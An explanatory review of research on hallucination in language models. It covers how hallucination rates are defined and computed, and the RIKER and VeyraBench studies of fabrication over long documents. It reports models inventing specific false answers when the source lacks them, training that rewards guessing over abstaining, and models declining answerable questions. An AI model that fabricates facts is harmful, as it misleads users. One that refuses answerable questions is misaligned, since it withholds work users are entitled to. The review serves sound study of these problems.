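# How the volume of source material and the incentives of training affect hallucination in language models

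## What counts as a hallucination, and how the rate is computed

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models mainly to answer questions, and some of the answers are fluent, specific and false. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

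Developers often try to reduce hallucination by giving the model documents to answer from. Even then, models make errors, and it is not obvious whether more documents make those errors rarer or more frequent. A separate line of research attributes hallucination to how developers train and test models, since a lucky guess usually earns credit and "I don't know" earns nothing. Both extra text and rewards can change how willing a model is to answer at all. Studies of either effect are hard to compare without knowing what each researcher counted as a hallucination and what they divided the count by.

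### Definitions, and three ways to go wrong

A hallucination is a plausible false statement, or a statement that the supplied source does not support, presented as fact. The two parts of this definition come from different traditions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the first, defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures consistency instead. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as a statement that conflicts with the supplied text or lacks support there, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. It treats truth about the world separately, as factuality.

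These definitions conflict in both directions, as examples in *HalluLens* show. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is false, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. If a model is instead given a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but still a hallucination. When a model is given documents, they are the sensible standard, and "Paris" should count as an error. In closed-book tests, where the model answers from what it learned in training, most testers judge answers by whether they are true instead, because they cannot inspect the training data. Even Bang and colleagues write their closed-book questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced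 models trained on it.

A model answering from documents can go wrong in at least three ways. Suppose it has the leases of forty shops, and someone asks for the notice period in the bakery's lease.

- The lease gives no notice period, and the model answers "ninety days". This is a fabrication: a specific answer to a question whose answer does not exist in the supplied material.
- The lease says sixty days, and the model reports the thirty days that belong to the florist next door. The fact is real, but the model has attached it to the wrong entity. *Where did you get that?* (2025), on tracing summaries back to their sources, has a category of "entity error" for this, illustrated by a summary that has the US drug regulator approving a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019.
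- The lease says sixty days, and the model answers "thirty days" because most leases in its training data say so. It has answered falsely from memory.

The florist's figure and the remembered figure produce identical replies, so a reader cannot tell which error occurred. Test designers get around this by controlling the source material. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) includes questions about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be a fabrication. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) uses a fictional universe of 8,780 uniquely named entities, such as guilds, so a model cannot answer from memory. Many of the entities share attributes, however, which gives a model many chances to report the right kind of value for the wrong entity.

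Real documents offer no such control, and citations don't reliably show where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words to cite, so the citation may look fine even though the answer did not come from it.

### Context, retrieval and abstention

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text a model receives when it answers, including instructions, the question and any documents, and its length is measured in tokens. The context window is the longest context a model can accept. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, put the windows of current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 at up to 1 million tokens. Token counts are only roughly comparable between models, because each developer splits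 text differently. Eliav had to correct estimated lengths by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the provider.

Documents reach the context in several ways. In what Roig calls context stuffing, the user or developer pastes everything in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages from a collection and puts them in the context before the model answers. In agentic retrieval, the model runs searches itself as it works.

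An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says the information is missing, whether or not that is right. A model that says the bakery's lease states no notice period has abstained, even if the lease does state one. Abstention differs from declining for safety reasons, and *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two inside the model. The researchers compared a model's average internal activity on different sets of prompts to find one direction for abstention and another for safety refusal. They then pushed the model along each direction while it answered an ordinary trivia question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama 3.1 said that it could not provide information on that when pushed towards refusal, and that there was no record of any such person when pushed towards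 abstention.

The second reply is also false, since the answer is Cleopatra. Whether it counts as an abstention or a wrong answer depends on the grader. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, lists refuting the question as one way a model can abstain. Bang and colleagues do not treat an attempt to correct the question as a refusal, so the same reply would be a hallucination under their rules. The survey also recognises partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer but then offers a guess.

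### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text that has no labels for true or false. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example exchanges, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. The score may come from checking the answer against a known solution, or from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences how to score answers.

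In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe reducing hallucinations as an important goal of the stages after pretraining, so it is fair to ask why so many remain afterward.

### Four things that "more source material" can mean

Experiments on the volume of source material vary at least four things: the total length of the context, the number of documents, the number of distractors, and whether the answer is present. A distractor is a supplied passage that is related to the question but does not answer it. Researchers call it a hard negative when a search system ranks it highly.

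Length is the easiest to vary and probably the least informative alone. Qin and colleagues assembled 6,550 questions with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, in which the passages needed for the answer filled a median of 0.66% of the text. Across four models, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of context length within a task was associated with a drop of 1.66 percentage points in the score, and the same step in reasoning depth (the number of reasoning steps that build on one another) with a drop of 1.60 points. These are associations, and the scores measure correctness rather than hallucination, but they suggest two contexts of equal length can differ a good deal in difficulty.

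The number of documents affects how well models find evidence. *CiteVQA* (2026) tests whether models can point to the page that supports an answer. One open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, found 64.4% of the relevant pages when given one document and 50.5% when given several. Several documents are usually longer than one, though, so this kind of comparison can mix the effect of number with the effect of length.

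The effect of distractors depends a good deal on how closely they resemble the evidence. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) pads its texts with sentences that are hard to tell from the relevant ones but provably do not affect the answer. The models' ability to retrieve the evidence was already breaking down at 128 sentences, or around 1,600 tokens, a tiny fraction of an advertised context window. *UNREAL* (2026) isolates the effect of the amount of surrounding text particularly well, because each question keeps the same evidence at the same relative position while the text around it grows from 8,000 to 100 million tokens.

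Whether the source material contains the answer affects both how often a model attempts a question and how often it hallucinates. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports on models that answer from a retrieved portion of a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. When that portion contained a correct answer, the models abstained on 1–11% of questions, compared with 16–38% overall. They also hallucinated in a smaller share of the answers they gave, though that share was still 38–47%.

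In ordinary use, these variables change together. A developer who raises the number of retrieved passages from five to twenty lengthens the context, adds documents and distractors, and makes it more likely that the context includes the answer. The last change should reduce errors, but the others may increase them. An overall effect near zero could therefore hide two large effects that cancel out.

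### Three denominators

Suppose a model gives *C* correct answers and *W* wrong answers on a test, and abstains *A* times. Researchers have published at least three different fractions called the "hallucination rate", all with *W* as the numerator.

To compute the rate, OpenAI divides by all questions, as does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026). Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions, leaving out abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, divides by the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions and partly correct answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of question answering over medical histories, uses much the same denominator.

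The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions without documents and gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. With documents, it gets 70 right, gets 28 wrong, and abstains on 2.

| Denominator | Formula | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | *W* / (*C* + *W* + *A*) | 30/100 = 30% | 28/100 = 28% |
| Attempted questions | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | 30/90 = 33% | 28/98 = 29% |
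| Questions not answered correctly | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | 30/40 = 75% | 28/30 = 93% |

Depending on which fraction they used, one researcher could correctly report that documents slightly reduced hallucination, and another that documents made it much worse. The first fraction is the chance that a question gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. The third is the chance that the model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer when it fails to produce the right one, and the documents made it far less likely to decline.

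The third fraction can rise when a model answers more questions correctly, even if it gives no more false answers. If the documents had turned all 10 abstentions into correct answers and left the 30 errors unchanged, the rate would have risen from 75% to 100%. A model can lower the other two fractions by answering very few questions. Any of the three can therefore mislead unless it is read alongside the accuracy and the abstention rate.

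Published results show gaps as wide as the invented ones. In *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. Llama gave wrong answers on 48% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 45%. Over all questions, the rates are about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, and over questions not answered correctly, they are about 9% and 91%. Llama got just 9% of the questions right, against 53% for GPT-4o, so few people would choose it for its low error count. *KGHaluBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of its questions correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, and the whole difference comes from how often each model abstained.

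Jackson and colleagues give GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the 61% of questions the model did not get right, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, not 81%.

All of these fractions depend on sorting the replies correctly. *MedMemoryBench* detects abstentions by searching for stock phrases, so an abstention in unusual wording may count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues use a language model as the judge, and its abstention labels matched their own checks about 97% of the time.

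Roig's fabrication rate covers a narrower set of questions than any of these, only those whose answer is missing from the documents. For these questions, abstaining is correct and any specific answer is an error. A model can therefore have a low fabrication rate and still often misread facts that the documents contain.

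## Invented answers about documents of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

Roig's March 2026 study, which produced that fabrication rate, is the largest direct test of whether more source material leads to more invented answers. It covered 35 open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, and used 172 billion tokens across more than 4,000 runs. Each model answered questions about business documents pasted into its context, totalling about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. The study's two main findings were that fabrication rises steeply with length and that no model stays below 10% at 200,000 tokens. The first is roughly right for 200,000 tokens but weaker for 128,000. The second depended on which models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and newer results have overturned it.

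The test, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), comes from Kamiwaza, the company where Roig works. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced the method in December 2025 with 33 models, and the March study followed. In June, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) extended it to 91 model configurations, including some of OpenAI's closed models. Signal65, the analyst firm that published the June report, labels it commissioned research, and the firm also supplied computing for the two earlier studies. No outside group has repeated any of the three studies, so they are best treated as one research programme.

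### How RIKER knows that an answer is invented

RIKER generates the facts first and then the documents, whereas most tests of document reading start with existing documents and have people write questions and answers about them. A program fills a database from pools of invented names that it generates. The database records who leased what from whom, when and for how much, and which optional clauses each lease lacks. Templates then turn the records into commercial leases, field reports by sales agents and staff evaluations, varying the tone, the order of the sections and the standard wording. No language model writes any of the text. Because every document draws on the same database, the agent who closes a lease appears under the same name in the field reports and staff evaluations.

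The questions come from the database too, so the program has the answers before any model reads a document. In the December run, about half the questions asked for a fact from one document, such as a monthly rent. Another 40% required several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. The remaining tenth were probes, questions with no answer in the documents. Some probes asked about a lease between parties who appear nowhere in the collection. The program took their names from an unused part of the pool, so they looked like the real ones. Other probes asked for a detail that a real lease doesn't include, such as an early termination fee.

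A program grades the replies against a key, with no person or language model judging them. For a probe, the key accepts only "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent.

This method cannot show where an invented answer came from. If a model gives the termination fee from a neighbouring lease, RIKER scores it the same as a figure that appears in no document. Some of these fabrications may therefore be real details attributed to the wrong entity.

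### What happened as the documents grew

The table gives fabrication rates for some of the models that appeared in more than one run. Each cell lists the rates at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, in that order.

| Model | December 2025 (%) | March 2026 (%) | June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0 / 7.9 / – | 1.2 / 3.2 / – | 1.2 / 6.2 / – |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2 / 22.9 / 78.6 | 7.0 / 13.8 / 69.5 | 8.3 / 15.2 / 69.5 |
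| GLM 4.7 | – | 16.3 / 10.4 / 46.7 | 17.6 / 13.6 / 46.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40.9 / 9.6 / 15.2 | 7.0 / 8.0 / 10.3 | 6.4 / 8.3 / 12.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4 / 47.1 / 48.9 | 28.1 / 38.8 / 43.3 | 30.9 / 39.7 / 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 / 53.3 / – | 49.5 / 56.7 / – | 50.7 / 58.7 / – |

The March figures are best cases because the study ran each model at four temperatures and the table shows only the lowest fabrication rate at each length. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. A user who had not run the same tests would probably see somewhat higher rates. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, fabricated on 3.4% of probes at the temperature that minimized fabrication and on 5.8% at the temperature that gave it the highest overall accuracy.

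GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers in the March study, at 1.19% for 32,000 tokens and 3.19% for 128,000. The rate nearly tripled, though the increase was two percentage points. GLM 4.5 cannot accept 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next's rate rose gradually across all three lengths.

GLM 4.6's rate of invented answers rose from 7% to 14% and then to about 70%, which looks more like a breakdown than a trend. The model also got worse at finding facts. In Lewis's run, its accuracy on single-document questions fell from 94% at the shortest length to 53% at the longest. Roig had tried to fix the model in the December study by raising its temperature from 0.4 to 1.0. That cut the number of endlessly repeating replies from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy dropped from 37% to 27%.

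In the March study, 26 models took the test at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, 19 fabricated more and 7 fabricated less, and the median change across all 26 was a rise of 3.8 points. All 11 models that were also tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, with a median rise of 9.6 points. These increases ranged from less than 1 point for Qwen3 4B to 62 points for GLM 4.6. For most models, the change with length was far smaller than the differences between models, whose rates at 32,000 tokens alone ranged from 1% to 78%.

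Some of the decreases don't mean the model improved. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had its rate of invented answers fall from 47% at 32,000 tokens to 28% at 128,000. Lewis found a similar fall, and reports that the model answered only 15% of single-document questions correctly at the shorter length and 13.5% at the longer one. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 24.5% to 28.5%, because replying "Unknown" to a probe earns credit.

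Temperature had a small and inconsistent effect on fabrication. Developers often set it to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, in the hope of more reliable answers. In the March study, a higher setting gave less fabrication in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and 0 did best in the other 42. A clearer drawback of 0 was endless repetition, which GLM 4.7 produced on 2.59% of questions at 200,000 tokens, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of 1.0. Few of these failures should affect the fabrication rates, because Roig found that probes rarely caused such loops.

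### Whether every model exceeds 10% at 200,000 tokens

Seven of the 35 models in the March study fabricated answers on fewer than 10% of probes at 32,000 tokens. Five of those seven were not tested at 200,000 tokens: GLM 4.5, GLM 4.5 Air, DeepSeek V3.1 and two MiniMax models. Of the other two, GLM 4.6 did far worse at 200,000 tokens, and Qwen3 Next fabricated on 10.25% of probes. The statement that no model stayed below 10% was accurate for the 11 models tested, but it is not good evidence that all models fail at this length, because most of the strongest candidates were missing and the best model tested only narrowly exceeded the threshold.

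The study also tested no closed models. Lewis tested some, along with newer open models, and 18 of 54 configurations fabricated on fewer than 10% of probes at 200,000 tokens. The best was Qwen3.5-397B, at 0.3%, with thinking turned on so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 fabricated on 0.7%, down from 1.6% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.4-Mini's rate was much higher, at 16.7%. The only closed models in the June run were OpenAI's, so there are no published RIKER results for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

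These 54 configurations represent fewer than 54 models, because many differ only in whether thinking is switched on or in the numerical precision at which the model is stored. All 54 were tested at all three lengths, which allows a fairer comparison. The number below 10% fell from 26 at 32,000 tokens to 18 at 200,000 tokens.

In the June results, 45 of 72 configurations fabricated more at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, and 27 fabricated less, which is a fairly weak tendency. The tendency was stronger at 200,000 tokens, where 46 of 54 configurations fabricated more than at 32,000, and the median change across all 54 was an increase of about 5 points.

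The March study calls length the strongest driver of increased fabrication, while Signal65 concludes that length affects hallucination less than it affects finding facts. Their numbers are similar, and for the older models sometimes identical to a tenth of a point, which suggests the two reports may share some runs or test files. Their conclusions differ mostly because Lewis compares the probes with questions that require several documents. At 200,000 tokens, accuracy fell by an average of 25.6% on those questions and 9.8% on the probes. Fabrication looks stable by comparison, but an average loss of 9.8% is hard to call small, and the models that were already weak account for much of it.

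### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Models that read documents well often fail to notice when something is missing from them. In the March study, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, yet fabricated on 50% of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% correctly but fabricated on only 3%. Size does not explain the gap. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rates were 40% for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 50% for 70 billion and 27% for 405 billion.

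Lewis's comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off make the separation clearer, because the model stays the same and only the setting changes. These are the results at 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Single-document accuracy, thinking off → on | Fabrication, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 92.5% → 94.6% | 69.9% → 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% → 97.1% | 15.9% → 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.1% → 99.7% | 14.4% → 28.4% |

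Turning on thinking nearly eliminated fabrication by Nemotron and barely changed how well it found facts. But it doubled the fabrication rate of Qwen3.6-27B, which then invented answers to more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B also had the highest single-document accuracy of all 91 configurations. A test made up only of single-document questions would have ranked it first, and a buyer relying on that ranking would have missed how often it fabricated.

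This can happen partly because most single-document questions have an answer, so a model that always offers one loses few points on them, even though it gets every probe wrong. The March study infers that the low-fabrication models were trained specifically to resist inventing answers. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how any model was trained, and the Nemotron result shows that a setting chosen at the time of use can make just as large a difference.

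RIKER's published scores don't include how often a model says "Unknown" when the answer is in the documents. On the ordinary questions, unnecessary abstentions and wrong facts both count as errors, so a model with a low fabrication rate could be good at recognising gaps or just cautious. Caution can't explain the best results, since Qwen3.5-397B with thinking got 99% on both kinds of question at 32,000 tokens. But the scores don't show how much caution contributes to weaker models' results or to the general loss of accuracy at longer lengths. The distinction between abstentions and wrong facts matters because, in a separate test that went up to 512,000 tokens, refusals rose and fabrications did not.

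### The December run and its eleven probes

The first RIKER results give much less support to the idea that fabrication rises with length. Qwen3 Next appeared to fabricate far less when given more to read, with a rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 13 of the 24 models tested at both lengths and fell for the other 11. Of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens, 7 had a lower rate there than at 32,000.

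Roig attributes the odd result for Qwen3 Next to a shortage of questions, and the test's design supports this explanation. The 32,000-token test had 110 questions, of which only about 11 were probes. Each model answered the whole set eight times. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's replies but adds no new questions, so a single probe that a model always gets wrong still raises its rate by 9 percentage points.

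The same study included a larger check with four sets of 150 probes each, on which Qwen3 Next averaged 19.9%. According to the paper's text, this check used the 128,000-token documents, but the paper's summary of its experiments lists it under 32,000. If the text is right, the main experiment's figure for 128,000 tokens was about 10 points too low. If the summary is right, the figure for 32,000 tokens was about 21 points too high.

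Even with 150 probes, a measured fabrication rate is quite uncertain. Qwen3 235B fabricated on 11.2% of one set of probes and 18.5% of another set about the same documents. That gap of 7 points is nearly twice the median rise between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in the March study, so a change of a few points in one model means little. The number of models whose rates rose is also limited evidence, because all the models tested at a given length answer the same questions. If the probes at 128,000 tokens happened to be harder, most models would get worse together. The increases at 200,000 tokens have the same weakness, but they are larger and more consistent, so they are harder to dismiss this way.

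### More documents as well as more tokens

Even a reliable increase would not show that length causes fabrication, because RIKER makes its collections longer by adding documents. In the December run, the collections at the three lengths held 110, 369 and 637 documents, with an average of roughly 300 tokens per document at each length. The number of leases rose from 10 to 37 to 60, and the number of field reports from 44 to 216 to 381.

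Each added document contains more people, dates and sums of money of the kinds used in the probes. Suppose a question is about the rent on a lease that does not exist. At 32,000 tokens there are ten real leases whose rent a model might report by mistake, and at 200,000 tokens there are sixty. A model could fabricate more often because it handles long text poorly, or because it has more near-matches to choose from. RIKER does not distinguish between these explanations.

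The documents and questions also differ from one length to the next. Roig tested how much the particular documents matter by generating three more collections of 128,000 tokens with the same settings. Across the four collections, overall accuracy varied by no more than 2.5 points for three fairly strong models and by 6.1 points for a weak one. This is reassuring about the choice of documents at a single length, but the test measured overall accuracy, and only a tenth of the questions are probes.

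Pasting sixty leases into a model instead of ten adds both length and near-matches, so which one causes the invented answers may not matter to someone deciding how many to paste, but it matters a great deal to anyone choosing a remedy. Removing similar but irrelevant leases should help if near-matches are to blame, even when the context stays long. If length is to blame, the total amount of text has to come down. Separating the two causes takes experiments that add text while keeping the relevant information the same.

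## A test to 512,000 tokens in which refusals rose and fabrications did not

Eliav's July 2026 test, VeyraBench, used texts more than twice as long as the longest in RIKER, and none of the five models fabricated anything. As the texts grew, the models increasingly declined to answer questions whose answers were in the text. The result is good evidence that some current models can avoid inventing facts even in very long texts. But VeyraBench's questions were probably easier than RIKER's, and one of the five models fabricated fairly often in another test.

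### Three kinds of question about an invented world

A program generated VeyraBench's 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures from tables of syllables and numbers. Each category has a fixed list of attributes, so every solar system has a star, a discoverer, a founding year and a diameter. Eliav cut the text to six lengths, from 34 entities to nearly all of them, and produced each version as markdown (headings and bulleted lists), plain text, prose and tables. The lengths are nominal, since the longest text has 512,000 tokens as tables but only 374,000 as plain text.

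At each length, the models answered 20 questions of each of these kinds, three times in every format:

- Recall questions ask for a stated fact, such as the name of the star in the Flasb system.
- False-premise questions give a wrong value and ask whether it is right. One gives the width of Flasb's star as 500 thousand kilometres, when the text has 412.
- Absent-fact questions ask for a detail that the text never gives about an entity it does describe. Only here is an abstention the correct reply.

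The test covered all six lengths for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It stopped at 128,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen models (27 billion and 35 billion parameters), which have smaller context windows.

The questions at each length concern different entities, so an apparent effect of length could come from harder questions. To check for this, Eliav drew 20 anchor questions from the shortest text and repeated them unchanged at every greater length. At least one trend proved false on this check. Gemini's recall in markdown seemed to improve from 90% at 256,000 tokens to 100% at 512,000, but its anchor scores were near the maximum at both lengths.

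The anchor facts may understate the effect of length. Each longer text begins with the shorter ones, so the anchors always sit in roughly the first 2,000 tokens, or about the first 0.4% of the longest text. Models often retrieve facts from the start of a text more easily than facts from the middle.

### Recall fell late, and refusals rose earlier

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98–100% of recall questions correctly in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku's score fell to 82–87% in three formats and to 38% in plain text. Sonnet 5 scored 85–97% at 256,000 tokens and 67–87% at 512,000. Gemini's scores fell much less and were still 93–100% at 512,000. No format was reliably best, since plain text was Haiku's worst at 128,000 tokens and Sonnet 5's best at 512,000.

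Abstentions on the false-premise questions rose sooner for some models. Eliav calls these abstentions refusals, although they have nothing to do with safety. The table shows the percentage of false-premise questions that each model declined.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 6 | 32 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
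| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen 27B | 1 | 0 | 13 | 36 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | – | – |

The text contained the right value every time, so all of these abstentions were errors. Eliav found that the models accepted the wrong value only 19 times in the whole dataset, and the highest rate for any combination of model, format and length was 8.3%.

Haiku poorly fits Eliav's description of refusals rising as a model approaches the limit of its context window. It declined 70% of the false-premise questions at 64,000 tokens, which is at most about half its window even after correcting for how it splits text into tokens. At that length it still answered at least 98% of recall questions, so it could evidently find facts in the text, yet it declined to correct false premises.

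The wording of the questions may partly explain the refusals. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when a user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral, abstentions rose by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma. A model that has to confirm a claim may reply that it can't. The wording in VeyraBench stayed the same as the text grew, so wording alone can't explain why refusals rose. It could explain why Haiku declined so many false-premise questions while still answering recall questions.

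Eliav also suggests that training may have penalised confident wrong answers and so taught models to abstain when unsure. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after that training, which the study did not do.

### Whether the models noticed that the facts were missing

The models gave no specific answer in any of their 5,760 replies to absent-fact questions. Those replies came from only 120 questions, 20 at each of six lengths, repeated across models, formats and runs. A more basic objection, which Eliav concedes, is that a model that declines every question also scores zero fabrications.

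That objection fails for most of the data. Of the 5,760 replies, 3,600 were about texts of 64,000 tokens or less, where the same models answered nearly every recall question correctly, so they were distinguishing facts in the text from missing ones. Gemini did so even at 512,000 tokens, with near-perfect recall and no fabrications in 240 replies.

At that length, Sonnet 5 failed on 20 of its 60 recall replies in markdown. Three in four of these failures were abstentions, and the other 5 or so were wrong answers, about 8% of all 60 replies. It attempted an answer in about 45 of the recall replies and in none of the absent-fact replies, so it was not just declining everything. But about one in nine of its recall answers was false, which the fabrication rate of zero doesn't show. The 8% is rough, because 5 wrong answers could come from only two questions, each asked three times.

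### Newer models are only part of the difference from RIKER

VeyraBench's fabrication rate of zero is close to RIKER's best results at 200,000 tokens, where Lewis measured rates of 0.3% and 0.7%. It conflicts with the results for the many other models that fabricated on a tenth or more of RIKER's probes. An obvious explanation is that Eliav tested newer models, since Roig's 35 were all available by the end of 2025.

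The Qwen results make this less convincing. Neither Qwen model fabricated in VeyraBench, where both ran with thinking turned off. But Lewis found that Qwen3.6-27B, also with thinking off, fabricated on 14% of RIKER's probes at just 32,000 tokens. Eliav gives the sizes of the Qwen models but not their versions, so the 27-billion-parameter model in VeyraBench may not be Qwen3.6-27B.

Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a cleaner comparison because both tests included it. It fabricated answers to about 17% of the questions about missing facts in *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026), averaged over all lengths, but in none of its 960 replies to such questions in VeyraBench. A newer model cannot explain that gap, so it must come from a difference between the tests, possibly in the instructions given to the models.

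### The effect of "Don't make it up"

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested the effect of such instructions. They took Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, summarised parts of it to reach each length, and inserted invented facts about the characters. Each model then answered 30 questions at once. Some asked for an inserted fact, some required an inference, and some concerned things the story never mentions. The texts ran from 10% to 100% of each model's maximum context, which was 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1 million for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

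The standard prompt instructed the model to give the most logical answer that followed from the text if the story did not state something explicitly. It offered no wording for saying that the information was missing. The other prompt added an instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" in such cases, prohibited any assumption, and ended with "Don't make it up." The experiment therefore tested permission to abstain and a warning against guessing together, and it can't separate their effects.

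These are the results at each model's maximum context:

| Model | Stated facts found, standard → added instruction | Fabrication, standard → added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 89% → 72% | 27% → 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 16% → 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 14% → 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 22% → 23% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax", but of the four models, only GPT-5 mini had a large one. With the instruction, it fabricated 17 points less, but it also found 17 points fewer of the stated facts and scored 20 points lower on inferences. Averaged over all lengths, DeepSeek fabricated 4.5 points less, and its score on stated facts fell by less than 1 point. The instruction had almost no effect on Gemini or Haiku.

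Length had a modest effect on fabrication in this experiment. Under the standard prompt, Haiku's rate at maximum context was about 5 points above its average over all lengths, DeepSeek's was about 3 points above, and the other two models' rates were within about 1 point of their averages.

GPT-5 mini is also a real example of the problem with counting only fabrications. In one arrangement of a further test, the researchers clustered ten facts around the middle of a full context. Under either prompt, the model found none of the facts and got none of the inferences right, yet it scored 100% for avoiding fabrication. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". Unlike Sonnet 5 in VeyraBench, GPT-5 mini showed no sign here of distinguishing present facts from missing ones.

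Other experiments suggest that inviting a model to abstain commonly leads to unnecessary abstentions. For *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), researchers removed the correct answers from the options for reading questions. Listing a "none" option reduced false answers for all eleven models but increased unnecessary abstentions for ten of them. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that an instruction to abstain was enough to bring GPT-4o's hallucination rate to 0%, but the model also declined 10% of answerable questions. In *MARO* (2026), a test on Korean policy reports, a system with a strict refusal instruction declined all 10 unanswerable questions in each run, along with 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those unnecessary abstentions, the system had retrieved the evidence it needed.

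VeyraBench's results, with no fabrications and many unnecessary abstentions, look much like this. Eliav does not print the prompt that accompanied the questions, but most of Sonnet 5's failed recall replies in markdown at 512,000 tokens were literally "insufficient information", so the prompt may have suggested the phrase. Roig's questions come with format instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which could discourage a model from replying that there is no number. Prompts could therefore account for some of the difference between the two tests, but probably not all of it, since Haiku still fabricated on about 18% of the questions about missing facts when Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told it not to make anything up.

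### What was missing from the text

RIKER's probes also include questions about entities that don't exist, while Eliav asked only about missing details of entities that do. A model has to rule out every lease in the collection to establish that a lease doesn't exist, but it can establish that the entry for Flasb lacks some detail just by finding and reading that entry. Entries average about 43 tokens in plain text.

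RIKER's questions about real leases are probably harder too, because a detail missing from one lease, such as a pet deposit, appears in others, and a model could wrongly use the value from one of those. VeyraBench seems not to have this problem. All its guilds have the same attributes, so a detail missing from one should be missing from all, and adding thousands more guilds gives the model no wrong value to use.

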